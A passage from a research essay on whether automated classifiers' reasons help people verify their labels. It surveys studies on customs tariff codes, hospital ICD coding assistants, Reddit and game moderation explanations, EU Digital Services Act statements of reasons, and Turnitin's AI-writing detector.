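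Five of the published extracts from the audit are meant to illustrate the program's errors. For a bicycle padlock, the table gives the program's code as 8301.10 and the specialists' as 8301.40. But the stated reason is that 8301.10 names padlocks and 8301.40 covers other locks, which supports the program. The entry for a wire filter basket has the same fault. Either someone swapped the codes or the verdicts are wrong, and a reader can notice this only because the table gives the reason beside the codes.

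Zhang and colleagues take the idea behind such a check from a study of AI tools for legal research, which separates whether an answer is correct from whether the cited source supports it. The study found unsupported or false statements in about 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI and about 33% from Westlaw's tool, although both retrieve real legal documents. A classifier can likewise give the right tariff code by accident, citing a rule that doesn't lead to it.

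A correct code with a bad reason would cause the shop owner trouble later. Suppose a program correctly gives 3916.90 for her filament but explains that "PLA products belong under 39.16". When she starts to sell PLA granules, she follows that explanation and declares them under 39.16 too, but they belong in 3907.70. She would have got both products right if the program had given her the rule about primary forms.

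An accuracy figure can't reveal this kind of fault because it measures only whether the codes are correct. The Chinese program makes it possible to check for the fault because it quotes the text that should support each code. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the quoted text supports the code, and they didn't test whether officers or sellers can tell whether it does.

### What importers do with a suggested code

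The evidence on people who declare goods is thinner than the evidence on customs officers. Grainger, a former customs practitioner, interviewed nine senior specialists in industry, government and international organisations, and drew on classroom discussions with company staff and owners of small businesses. The software company Avalara, which sells tariff classification tools, sponsored his article. He collected anecdotes and didn't measure how common each habit is.

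His informants described several shortcuts. Some importers copy the code from the supplier's invoice, though the supplier may have made a mistake or chosen a code with a low duty to make the goods look cheaper. Others reuse the code from last time, even though the WCO revises the scheme about every five years, or search for one on Google. Some justify a code by saying "The software told us". Inexperienced staff were especially tempted to take shortcuts when the paperwork overwhelmed them. None of these shortcuts gives the importer a reason to show an auditor.

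Some of the software gave Grainger no reasons she could show for its codes. She asked a WCO prototype trained on past customs declarations to classify a drone. It offered three codes with probabilities of 54.16%, 23.96% and 21.88%, none of them under the heading for unmanned aircraft that the WCO introduced in 2022. These add up to exactly 100%, as if no other code were possible. For "pet mouse", the prototype suggested the heading that covers rat poison. A Nigerian government tool classified a drone as a light helicopter with 99.65% confidence.

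An importer could catch the last error by reading the description of the heading, because she knows her mouse is alive. The helicopter error is harder to catch, because a drone resembles a helicopter and she may not know that a newer heading exists. Grainger concludes that such tools can put users with little knowledge at risk unless the tools clearly explain how they reached the code.

Grainger prefers programs that ask the user questions. The Canada Tariff Finder, a free public service, asks for details such as the fabric of a man's blazer before it suggests a code. By changing an answer to see whether the code changes, the user can produce her own counterfactual explanation and learn which property of the blazer matters. Several of Grainger's interviewees found such software remarkably reliable when the product information was complete, but he cites no test of whether importers make fewer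 mistakes with it.

Importers also get little chance to learn from their errors. Customs authorities often check codes in audits every few years instead of at the border, so an importer may use a wrong code many times before anyone objects.

A company that wants certainty earlier can ask the authority for a binding ruling, which is valid for three years in the European Union. A ruling suits a smartwatch manufacturer, which can wait weeks and has millions at stake, far better than a shop that has sold one spool of filament.

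## Diagnosis codes in hospitals

Hospital coders work with their classification scheme every day, unlike the shop owner with her spool of filament. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary, and a coder translates it into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. Taiwan uses ICD-10-CM, the American version of the tenth revision, which has about 71,900 diagnosis codes. For example, I10 stands for ordinary high blood pressure and E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications. A stay usually gets several codes, and in many countries they help determine how much the hospital is paid.

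Taiwanese hospitals employ certified coders, who take about 22 minutes to code an average inpatient record. A coder has the record in front of her and knows the rules, so she can check a code suggested by a program even if the program gives no reason for it.

### Ten coders in Taiwan

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, report a randomised trial at a university hospital in Kaohsiung. Eleven coders enrolled, but one who was close to retirement refused to use the AI interface and withdrew. The other ten had an average of 12 years' experience. For 13 weeks in late 2024, they rotated weekly between coding by hand and using an assistant that suggested codes. The assistant ran on HAN (an older type of neural network), PubMedGPT-2 (a small language model trained on medical abstracts) or BioMistral (a larger medical language model). Coders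 knew when they had AI assistance but not which model they were using.

Across 10,688 discharge summaries, coders were significantly faster with each of the three models than by hand. They saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, followed by BioMistral and HAN, but BioMistral was the most accurate. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrong suggestions and missed codes, was at least 0.75, compared with 0.53 for PubMedGPT-2 and 0.22 for HAN. Coders were faster even with HAN, which found about one in six of the codes they assigned.

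The timing of the trial may explain part of this. Coders used AI for 37.26% of their summaries in October, 79.63% in November and 90.59% in December. Most of the manual coding therefore happened early, and anything else that made the department faster over those months would look like an effect of AI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week.

They describe the rise in use as rapid uptake and credit the support of managers, the IT department and training sessions. They also infer that coders can quickly develop trust in such a tool, although the trial measured satisfaction, not trust. However, a schedule determined which coders worked with AI each week, and the hospital's switch to a new ICD version cut that schedule short. The percentages therefore show how much of the work involved AI, not how much the coders wanted to use it.

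Dai and colleagues report that coders were as accurate with AI as without it, but the main text gives no figures for this comparison. The F1 scores can't be used to check the claim, because the codes that coders saved during the trial seem to have served as the correct answers. If so, a wrong suggestion that a coder accepted would have counted as correct.

The interface also asked coders at random moments how satisfied they were, which produced 1,947 ratings. Coders were most satisfied with BioMistral and least satisfied with HAN. Those with less than ten years of experience were less satisfied than their senior colleagues, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that experienced coders use the suggestions to check their own judgement, while junior coders may be unsure how to validate them. Among the people who judged insect photographs, novices showed more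 trust than experienced participants, but even the junior coders in Kaohsiung were certified and had to answer for the codes they saved. The evidence is thin because all the ratings came from ten people, almost 200 each on average, so a difference between groups may reflect the opinions of two or three coders.

### What the coders saw beside each code

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier version of the interface in *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*. That version lists each suggested code with a tick box, a description in Chinese and English, and a confidence score. A separate button highlights key medical terms in the discharge summary. The 2026 paper mentions highlights only for HAN, so coders working with the two language models probably saw just the description and the score.

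The description is more useful to a coder than to a layperson. A coder who reads "Type 2 diabetes without complications" knows which rules to apply and what to look for in the record. She has to check the record because the suggested codes often need correcting. In a review of 2,632 cases from 2023, PubMedGPT-2's full list of codes matched the coders' list in only about 17%. In another 60%, the model got the main diagnosis right but at least one other code wrong.

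The trial can't show whether highlights helped, because no group used the same model with and without them. Coders liked HAN least, but it also made by far the worst suggestions. Dai and colleagues don't report how often coders pressed the button or accepted a wrong code. The trial suggests that people who know the coding scheme will work with suggestions that come with almost no reasons.

An earlier Taiwanese test supports the same conclusion. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) had eight coders work first by hand and then with a program's suggested codes. The coders' median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92, while their median time stayed at about five minutes and 40 seconds. The program could also highlight the words that led it to suggest a code, but the researchers put this feature on a separate page for training new coders, and coders in the main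 test received only the codes. Because the coders always worked by hand first, practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Fifteen coders in Scandinavia

In Norway and Sweden, junior doctors often assign the diagnosis codes and medical secretaries check them. Norway's auditor general found that up to 40% of the main diagnoses for lung diseases were wrong in selected records from 2017. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research developed Easy-ICD to help with coding. It suggests five to seven codes for each text.

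Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested Easy-ICD with 15 people, 11 of whom had more than five years of coding experience. Each coded ten long and ten short notes from a Swedish department for digestive diseases. One group used Easy-ICD only for the short notes, and the other only for the long notes. The table gives the median time per note and the share of notes coded correctly, as judged by a senior Swedish coder.

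| | Long notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Six Norwegians, three Swedes | By hand: 270 s, 62% correct | With Easy-ICD: 119 s, 70% correct |
| One Norwegian, five Swedes | With Easy-ICD: 122 s, 67% correct | By hand: 102 s, 60% correct |

Chomutare and colleagues found that the tool reduced the median time to code long notes by 46%. They found no significant difference in time for short notes, and the gains in accuracy were not statistically significant for either length.

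Easy-ICD may have saved less time on long notes than it appears to have, because the notes were in Swedish and the group that used the tool for the long ones was almost entirely Swedish. That group was also somewhat faster on the short notes, which it coded by hand. The difference between the groups is less likely to explain the improvement in accuracy, because both groups were more accurate with the tool than without it. Over all 300 notes, coders were right 69% of the time with Easy-ICD and 61% without it, though the improvement could be due to chance.

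The trial's published plan, Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues (2024), *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding*, describes a kind of reason that Easy-ICD did offer, a colour-coded display meant to explain its suggestions. The group without the tool saw neither the suggestions nor the display, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The researchers also planned to examine how often coders adopted wrong suggestions, which would have come close to measuring appropriate reliance, but the 2025 paper does not report this.

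### Passages from the record as reasons

The most common proposal for giving coders reasons is to show them where in the record a code comes from. An evidence passage is a word, phrase or sentence in the discharge summary that the program highlights as support for one of the perhaps 15 codes given to that summary.

For example, a discharge summary might include these sentences:

> The patient has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin. She came in with fever and a cough, and an X-ray showed pneumonia.

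The program suggests E11.9 and marks "has type 2 diabetes" in the patient's record. The coder can confirm the diagnosis without searching several pages. But the code also says "without complications", and no single passage can prove that. If a later paragraph mentions kidney disease caused by the diabetes, the code is wrong even though the marked passage is accurate. A coder knows to look for complications. Someone who doesn't know the coding scheme would see "type 2 diabetes" in both the record and the code's name, and would probably accept the code.

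Evidence passages also can't reveal a missing code, because the program marks passages only for the codes it suggests. BioMistral could not suggest Z86.16, the code for a past COVID-19 infection, because its training records from 2019 to 2021 did not contain it. Even its best version found only about 75% of the codes that coders assigned during the Kaohsiung trial. A coder who read only the marked passages would save time but might miss many of the remaining codes.

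Research on automated coding is far ahead of its use in hospitals. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025. Eleven described some method of explaining the codes, and three had reached pilot testing.

### Testing whether the passage mattered

A passage can support a code without having led the program to it. Researchers test this by changing the text and running the classifier again. Let x be the whole discharge summary, r the marked passage, and p the probability that the classifier gives the code. The two standard measures are

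comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

Suppose the classifier gives E11.9 a probability of 0.92 for the whole summary, 0.35 without the marked words, and 0.88 for the marked words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.57 and sufficiency is 0.04. A faithful passage should have high comprehensiveness, because the classifier relies on it, and low sufficiency, because the classifier relies on little else.

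The two measures can give conflicting results. If the classifier can also infer diabetes from "metformin", removing the marked words might lower the probability only to 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then just 0.07 because the marked words are only part of the reason for the code, even though they would be enough for it on their own.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, applied both tests in a slightly different form. They measured how much less accurate a classifier became across many summaries, not how far the probability of a single code fell. Their three classifiers, CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, use a technique called attention. For each code, the classifier gives every word j a weight aⱼ and calculates

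p = σ(z · Σⱼ aⱼtⱼ).

Here tⱼ is a list of numbers that represents the word, z is a list of numbers that the classifier learned for the code, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. An attention-based reason consists of the words with the largest weights. These weights are used in the calculation, but researchers dispute whether they show what determined the outcome.

The 200 words or word parts that PLM-ICD weighted most heavily made up only 11% to 16% of the text. When the classifier received only these, its precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most frequent codes and by about 25% on the full set. Removing the most heavily weighted words hurt LAAT most and PLM-ICD much less. Li and colleagues think PLM-ICD could recover the diagnosis from the remaining text because it had already learned from large amounts of medical text. Its highlighted words were thus largely sufficient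 but often not necessary, as in the example with metformin.

### Testing whether coders agree with the passage

A passage can pass these tests, which need no human judgement, and still look odd to a coder. Researchers therefore also measure plausibility, either by asking doctors to rate how informative a passage is or by comparing the program's passages with those that professionals have marked.

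*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compares the words marked by a classifier with 586 passages that professional coders had marked in 61 discharge summaries. Of the two versions tested, the one trained on passages marked by coders found at least one of the right words in roughly 80% of cases, but it seldom marked exactly the same words as the coders. In about half of the cases where it missed the coders' passage completely, the words it marked had the same meaning, for example because the diagnosis appeared in several places.

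Some disagreements show what the classifier had learned. For high blood pressure, it marked the word "hypertension" but also a drug for the condition, and for shingles it marked "acyclovir". The drug may well have influenced the code, so the passage could be faithful, but it is weak support because doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. The coders' markings had faults too, such as one that included only "in the distant past" for a history of smoking.

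Beckh and colleagues also found that the classifiers were more likely to miss a code when they marked few words for it. They tested only passages drawn from the classifier itself. Li and colleagues compared three sources of passages on 150 discharge summaries in which medical professionals had marked the evidence:

- Attention-based passages consisted of the 200 words or word parts to which the classifier gave the most weight.
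- Entity-based passages came from an existing collection that links medical terms to codes, such as "T2DM" to E11.9.
- For model-written reasons, a language model received the summary and a code and had to pick out the supporting passages.

| Source of the passages | Agreement on whole passages (F1) | Agreement on single words (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, three classifiers | 0.1–0.7% | 3–5% |
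| Linked medical terms | 10% | 6% |
| Language models, four versions | 14–22% | 21–30% |

The language models agreed best with the professionals, especially Google's Gemini 2 Flash. But the attention-based passages were at a disadvantage because the professionals had marked only about 13 words or word parts per code on average. A program that always marks 200 could reach an F1 of only about 12%, even if it found all of them. When Li and colleagues limited PLM-ICD to 50 words and the 50 most frequent codes, its agreement on single words was still only 8% to 10%. The scores for the linked terms were also too low, because the collection sometimes used a different code for the same event, such as a fall.

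Li and colleagues tested only the attention-based passages for faithfulness, so the language models' advantage was shown only for plausibility. A passage that a language model picks for a finished code can't explain how the classifier arrived at that code, and the same is true of the justifications that a second model wrote for examination answers. Unlike those justifications, though, the passage is in the record, where a coder can find it and judge it herself. All the codes in this comparison came from real hospital records, so the study doesn't show which passages the language models would have marked as support for a wrong code.

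Programs can also learn to mark more convincing passages. When Li and colleagues gave Gemini a few examples marked by professionals, its agreement with them on single words rose by about half on average for the five most frequent codes. They also trained classifiers on passages Gemini had marked. One method left coding accuracy almost unchanged and improved agreement by only about one percentage point. The other made the passages several times more plausible than PLM-ICD's but made the coding less accurate, with the average F1 per code falling from 61% to 53%.

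## Removed posts on social media

People who post on social media usually learn about a label only after a person or a program has decided that their post breaks a rule and taken it down, whereas a hospital coder can reject a suggested code before it takes effect. A reason could show them that the removal was a mistake or teach them a rule they didn't know. Researchers have mostly studied whether reasons make people feel fairly treated and follow the rules, and have rarely studied whether reasons help people recognise mistakes.

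Much of this research is about Reddit, a site with more than a million communities. Volunteer moderators run each community, and many communities publish their own rules. Moderators can also set up a bot such as AutoModerator, which acts on posts that match a pattern, such as a keyword or a title in the wrong format. Unlike the classifiers in customs and hospitals, such a bot doesn't learn from examples. When it names the pattern that a post matched, the reason is faithful, because the match triggered the removal, but the removal can still be wrong. If a community tries to ban insults by listing words, the bot will also remove a post by someone who quotes one of them to ask for help.

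### Guessing at the cause

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) is a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had just been removed by volunteers or simple bots. A script picked recent posts at random, waited three hours, checked which ones moderators had removed, and invited the users who had posted them to take the survey. About 8% answered.

Forty-two per cent of respondents learned that their post had been removed only when they were invited to take the survey. Reddit didn't notify users automatically, and they could still see the removed post on their own profile page. Sixty per cent disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. Of the 849 people who described their reaction in their own words, 37% did not understand why their post was removed, 29% were frustrated, and 18% accepted the removal as appropriate.

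Many people who were given no reason for a removal guessed at one. Some thought the moderators were politically biased, including one who had received no notice and felt "punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions". Others argued that the removal must be wrong because readers had liked the post. Jhaver and colleagues call such guesses folk theories. They could not tell how many were accurate, since they did not know each community's norms and did not check whether the removals were correct.

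The table shows how respondents' opinions varied with their experience. The figures are regression coefficients that account for age, education, gender and history on Reddit. A positive figure means respondents tended to agree more when the factor applied to them more strongly, and a dash means there was no statistically significant link.

| Factor | "The removal was fair" | Likely to post there again |
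|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Explanation gave new information | 0.20 | – |
| Found the community's rules clear | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Read the rules before posting | −0.31 | – |
| Expected the removal | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.12 | −0.14 |

Forty per cent of respondents had received an explanation, and they were more likely than the others to consider the removal fair and slightly more likely to say they would post in the community again. The form of the explanation (a comment, a private message or a short tag on the post) made no significant difference, and neither did whether respondents thought a person or a bot had given it. Jhaver and colleagues, who have been moderators, point out that people and bots often send the same prepared texts.

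According to the paper's abstract, users who had read the guidelines were more likely to see the removal as fair, but the analysis in the paper showed the opposite. People who had skipped the rules could accept that they had broken one, and one respondent "felt bad that I had not read the rules". Those who had read the rules and tried to follow them had more reason to suspect a mistake or blame a vague rule. One community removed a post because it "didn't fit the aesthetic", a standard the poster thought it had met. It is also possible that people angry about a removal were more likely to claim they had read the rules.

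Some respondents would have learned nothing new from an explanation because they already understood the rule and disagreed with it. One had posted a question outside the thread reserved for questions because questions there often went unanswered. A few described themselves as trolls and had expected the removal.

The survey also can't show whether explanations led people to accept the right removals. If an explanation makes everyone feel more fairly treated, people whose posts broke no rule may not object when those posts are removed.

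### Reasons as lessons

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), a larger study, examined what people did after a removal instead of asking how they felt. It used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, where volunteers and bots again made the decisions. The researchers analysed the texts of the explanations with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds themes from words that tend to occur together. The explanations often told users about community norms. The researchers then linked the explanations to how many posts a user later submitted and how many moderators removed.

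People who received explanations tended to do better in the same community afterwards, and it made no difference whether a person or a bot explained the removal. The researchers recommend that communities educate users instead of punishing them.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that explanations caused the improvement. Suppose one community has short, clear rules, explains every removal and removes 10% of posts, while another has confusing rules, explains nothing and removes 30%. People who receive explanations will then have fewer posts removed later, even if nobody reads the explanations. Moderators may also explain removals mainly to people who seem willing to learn. And a user can avoid further removals by posting less or by finding wording that the bot doesn't catch.

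The UF Warrington College of Business describes a study with similar results, in which Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor examined about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that received more upvotes, and the association was stronger when they had received an explanation. This study was also observational rather than experimental.

Explanations that moderators post publicly may also teach other readers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) covers 85.5 million posts in two large communities, r/askreddit and r/science. People who had seen an explanation for the removal of someone else's post became more active than similar people who had not. Matching similar people makes the comparison fairer, but greater activity does not show that they had learned the rules.

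### When longer explanations went with more violations

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 that came with explanations. They inferred who had moderated each post from the name of the account that sent the explanation. Bots sent 86% of the explanations, personal accounts 9%, and shared moderator team accounts 5%. Usernames are an imperfect guide because some bots have ordinary ones.

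To measure self-censorship, the researchers compared how much a user posted in a fixed period before and after the removal:

x = ln(posts after / (posts before + 1)), P(self-censorship) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))).

The added 1 stands for the removed post. If a user wrote nine other posts before the removal and ten after it, x is 0 and the probability of self-censorship is about 7%. If she wrote only two afterwards, it rises to 42%. A second formula gives a probability of resistance, which is close to 0 for most people and rises steeply once further removals become about as frequent as the posts that follow. Compliance is the absence of both:

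P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) · (1 − P(resistance)).

A user who kept posting exactly as before, without another removal, counts as about 93% compliant by this measure. She may have learned the rule or just not been caught again.

Users complied most and censored themselves least after bots removed their posts. They withdrew most after a message from a shared team account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users take a bot's decision less personally, and that a team account makes an appeal seem hopeless. However, more than half of the bots' removals were about the user's account, for instance because it was new or had too few points from other users' votes, so the user only had to wait. Removals by bots had better results for every type of violation, but moderators may handle the worst cases of each type themselves.

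Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, with a slope of 0.19 for account problems and 0.90 for harmful or illegal content. Zhou and colleagues call this an irony of effort, in which a long justification may signal that the matter is serious and provoke defiance. But the slope was almost as steep (0.80) for low-quality posts, which are minor violations.

Messages with more logical connecting words were associated with less resistance from users after formatting violations, which are easy to correct, but with more resistance after problems with an account. If a post's title lacks a required tag, the user can follow the reasoning and add it. Someone who posted abuse on purpose has nothing to learn from a longer explanation of why abuse is forbidden.

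The researchers did not assign messages at random, so other factors may explain these links. Moderators may write more to people who have already caused trouble, and communities whose standard messages are long may enforce their rules more strictly. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Harmful or illegal content accounted for about 1% of the removals. Every user in the study received some explanation, so the results can't show that saying nothing would have worked better.

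### Judging the removal of someone else's post

An experiment can separate the effect of an explanation from the circumstances in which people receive it. *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports one conducted in April 2020 with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants saw a post containing either profanity or hate speech, and then a notice that it had been removed. The notice attributed the removal to an employee called John, Joost or Pedro, or to an algorithm called ModerHate. The employee and the algorithm were both fictional, so no classifier judged the posts.

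One version of the notice said only that the post broke the platform's rules. Another added a link to the community guidelines, and a third named the specific reason, profanity or hate speech. Participants then rated how transparent the process was on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Rules broken, no details | Link to the guidelines | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.90 | 5.00 | 5.26 |
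| Employee | 4.66 | 5.02 | 5.33 |

Without details, the algorithm seemed more transparent than the employee, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people assume that a program applies a fixed rule, while a person might have any motive. Adding a link or a specific reason almost eliminated the difference.

All six averages are above the midpoint of the scale, although one of the statements participants rated was that users had received detailed information about the removal. Even people who had received no details leaned towards agreeing. A notice can seem open without containing much information, like the placebo explanations for food recommendations.

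The link to the guidelines lowered trust in the algorithm by about a quarter of a point compared with the notice without details, and the perceived fairness of its decision by slightly more. When an employee had removed the post, the link made almost no difference to perceived fairness. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect a personal answer from an algorithm and that a general page disappoints them. A link also leaves readers to find out which of many rules applies, which is hardest for those who don't know the rules. Naming the specific reason made the process seem more transparent, but not fairer or more trustworthy.

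The participants judged posts by strangers, and people may react differently when a platform removes their own. The researchers also chose offensive posts, so almost every removal was justified, and the experiment can't show whether a specific reason would help anyone notice an unjustified one. Facebook funded the study but, according to the researchers, had no influence on it.

### Showing a banned player what she wrote

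Companies that run online games also punish players for abusive messages, and automated systems often decide who gets a ban. The game *League of Legends*, for example, has shown penalised players the part of the chat that led to the penalty. Holland, Sparrow and Smith (2025), in *Explaining Toxicity in Multiplayer Games*, planned an experiment to find out whether techniques from explainable AI would work better than this. Suppose that a player has written "You are a clown". The plan describes three ways of explaining her ban:

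- The chat log shows her the message.
- A counterfactual explanation shows an acceptable version, such as "You are a beginner".
- A highlight marks how strongly the system considers each word toxic, so "clown" would stand out.

It also describes different ways to deliver these explanations. A player might read a fixed text, question a language model, or type in other messages to see how the system would judge them. The researchers warn that good counterfactuals for text are hard to generate, since changing a word usually changes what the sentence means. For example, the system might accept "You are a beginner", but that isn't what the player wanted to say.

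*Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (Holland, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) compared players' reactions to six explanations of an automated temporary ban. The methods from explainable AI had only minor advantages over the best explanation that games already use. Perceived fairness and players' feelings depended most on whether the explanation contained evidence of the offence.

A player who sees her own message can remember the situation and judge whether it was an insult or a joke between friends, without knowing how the model works. The evidence supports Fok and Weld's view that a reason helps when a person can use it to check the label. However, Holland and colleagues measured players' perceptions and emotions, not whether they could tell a deserved ban from a mistaken one. The player also can't learn from the message alone which rule the game applied, so if she thought "clown"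 was harmless, she needs to see the rule as well.

### What Article 17 requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies that store users' content to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account because they consider the content illegal or contrary to their terms. The statement must give both the facts and the rule behind the decision. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the obligation covers both removal and demotion (showing a post to fewer people). It applies whether a person, a simple bot or a learned classifier made the decision.

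*Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain. The examples here are invented, for someone whose advertisement a marketplace has removed.

| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, where and for how long it applies | "We have permanently removed your advertisement throughout the EU." |
| The facts and circumstances | "It offers a hunting knife for sale." |
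| Whether automated means were used | "A program found the advertisement, and an employee decided to remove it." |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | "Section 4 of our terms prohibits the sale of weapons, including hunting knives." |
| The possibilities for redress | "You can object to this decision here." |

If the seller was offering a bread knife, she can see from the statement that the company got the facts wrong, and she knows what to dispute. With only "Your advertisement violates our terms", she would have to guess the reason. In the terms used for the earlier cases, Article 17 requires a rule citation and evidence from the input. It doesn't require the company to explain how its classifier reached the label, for example by showing a score or highlighted words. Data-protection law gives a separate right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

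*Article 17* requires the company to disclose that it used automated means even if a program only found the post. The statement must also be clear, easily comprehensible and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026), the law gives no benchmark for this, so in practice companies decide how much detail is enough. GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, argues in a complaint against YouTube that a statement must be tailored to the case and identify the aspect of the content at issue.

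### Millions of statements a day

Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone can read the database and programs can process it. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day.

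Almost all statements refer to the company's own terms rather than a law. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an earlier analysis of the database, estimated the share at over 99.8%, according to Ranucci and colleagues. Companies can invoke their own terms more easily than laws that differ from country to country. A user who wants to check such a label therefore has to know the company's rules, which are often broad.

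Ranucci and colleagues summarise other research on the quality of the statements. Companies rarely fill in the optional fields that would add detail, and their free-text explanations are often formulaic and generated by machine. In one analysis, nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the category they had to choose. Two researchers who tried to link 100 TikTok statements to clauses in the company's rules found many catch-all phrases in both the statements and the rules.

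The form may encourage vague answers. For each decision, a company must choose one of 17 broad categories. Fourteen name a type of problem, such as animal welfare or the protection of minors, and the other three are catch-alls, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The subcategories overlap. Age restrictions, for instance, appear under both the protection of minors and that catch-all, so a company that removes a post for breaking its age rules can truthfully choose either. The form has no instructions on which to prefer.

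Ranucci and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 assign the 17 categories to passages from the terms of 31 services. It chose the catch-all category most often, in 21% of its assignments. But in a sample that one researcher labelled by hand, only about 30% of the model's assignments matched the researcher's, so the team relies mainly on the overlaps in the official list. They recommend separate lists for different kinds of services and more mandatory fields that record which kind of rule the company applied.

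The public statements don't include the removed posts. Someone who receives a statement can compare it with what she wrote, but a researcher who reads it in the database can't, and therefore can't tell whether the label was right. Researchers can use the database to study how companies word their reasons, but those reasons probably look less informative to them than to the person affected, who knows which post was removed.

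New templates and instructions for the platforms' periodic transparency reports took effect in July 2025, and the Commission adjusted the database to match. Trujillo and colleagues still found problems with format, timeliness, consistency and completeness on all eight platforms, although some did better than others. Facebook and Instagram, for example, submitted nothing for two days at the end of July and then caught up.

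Some inconsistencies concern whether a person was involved in the decision. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies that found X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports but did not describe the same actions as fully automated in the database. The companies may have counted differently, but the public can't tell from these records how often a classifier removed a post without anyone looking at it.

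## AI-writing detectors in universities

When a program labels a student's essay as AI-written, the student can't disprove the label by showing the essay, whereas a seller whose advertisement for a bread knife is removed can show that the item is a bread knife. If the student wrote the essay herself, she knows the label is wrong, but her teacher can't tell from the text, and the program gives neither of them anything to check.

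### How Turnitin arrives at a percentage

Turnitin is an American company whose software checks students' work for plagiarism by comparing it with a large collection of existing texts. On 4 April 2023 it added a detector for AI writing, which showed teachers a new percentage in their usual report. Vanderbilt University's *Turnitin’s New AI Writing Detection (and what it means for your teaching)* (2023) warned staff that "we have no insight into how it works".

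Turnitin (2023) outlined its method. The program cut a paper into overlapping segments of about five to ten sentences, so that it could assess each sentence in context, and gave each sentence a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI). After an update in October 2026, Turnitin still scores each sentence in context and labels those above a certain threshold as AI. The percentage it reports is the share of sentences with that label.

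If Turnitin scores 30 of an essay's 40 sentences above its threshold, the teacher sees 75%. If it scores only seven above the threshold, the result is 17.5%, but the teacher sees an asterisk instead, because Turnitin hides results from 1% to 19% to avoid false positives. It ignores lists, tables and references, and it needs at least 300 words of prose.

A result of 75% means that the program labels 75% of the text as AI-written, but readers can easily mistake it for the probability that the student used AI. Even a result of 100% doesn't mean that the program is certain, because a sentence that scores just above the threshold counts as much as one that scores 1. According to Turnitin, results for texts of only a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing" because the program judges them as a single segment.

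The report also highlights the sentences that the program attributes to AI. Unlike the highlights in earlier cases, these only repeat the label and don't mark the features that led to it. Turnitin's general explanation is that language models tend to choose probable next words, people write less predictably, and its classifiers have learned to detect the difference. For example, "impact" is more probable than "wallop" after "The results had a significant". But a teacher can't see how probable the words in an essay were, and people write predictable sentences too, perhaps especially in a second language. Even a reason that accurately explained the label, such as "this sentence is unusually predictable", would not tell her who wrote the sentence.

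### Why Vanderbilt switched it off

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI-writing detector on 16 August 2023, after several months of testing and meetings with the company. Vanderbilt University (2023) complained that Turnitin had said only that the tool looks for patterns common in AI writing, not what those patterns are. Publishing the patterns would not have resolved the university's other concerns. Vanderbilt expected false positives, cited evidence that detectors are more likely to flag people who aren't native speakers of English, and had privacy concerns about sending students' work to other companies' detectors instead.

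Vanderbilt calculated that, at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022 could have been wrongly flagged.

At a 1% rate, 750 is an upper estimate because it assumes that all 75,000 papers were written entirely by people, the only documents to which Turnitin's rate applies. If a fifth of the papers contained AI writing, 60,000 would remain and the estimate would fall to 600. The assumption was nearly true of 2022, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November, but it is much less realistic now. If the true rate were above 1%, 750 would be too low.

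A detector that gave reasons for its labels could still make 750 mistakes, but a teacher might recognise some of them. With only a percentage, she cannot tell the innocent students' papers from the others.

### Nothing to compare the essay with

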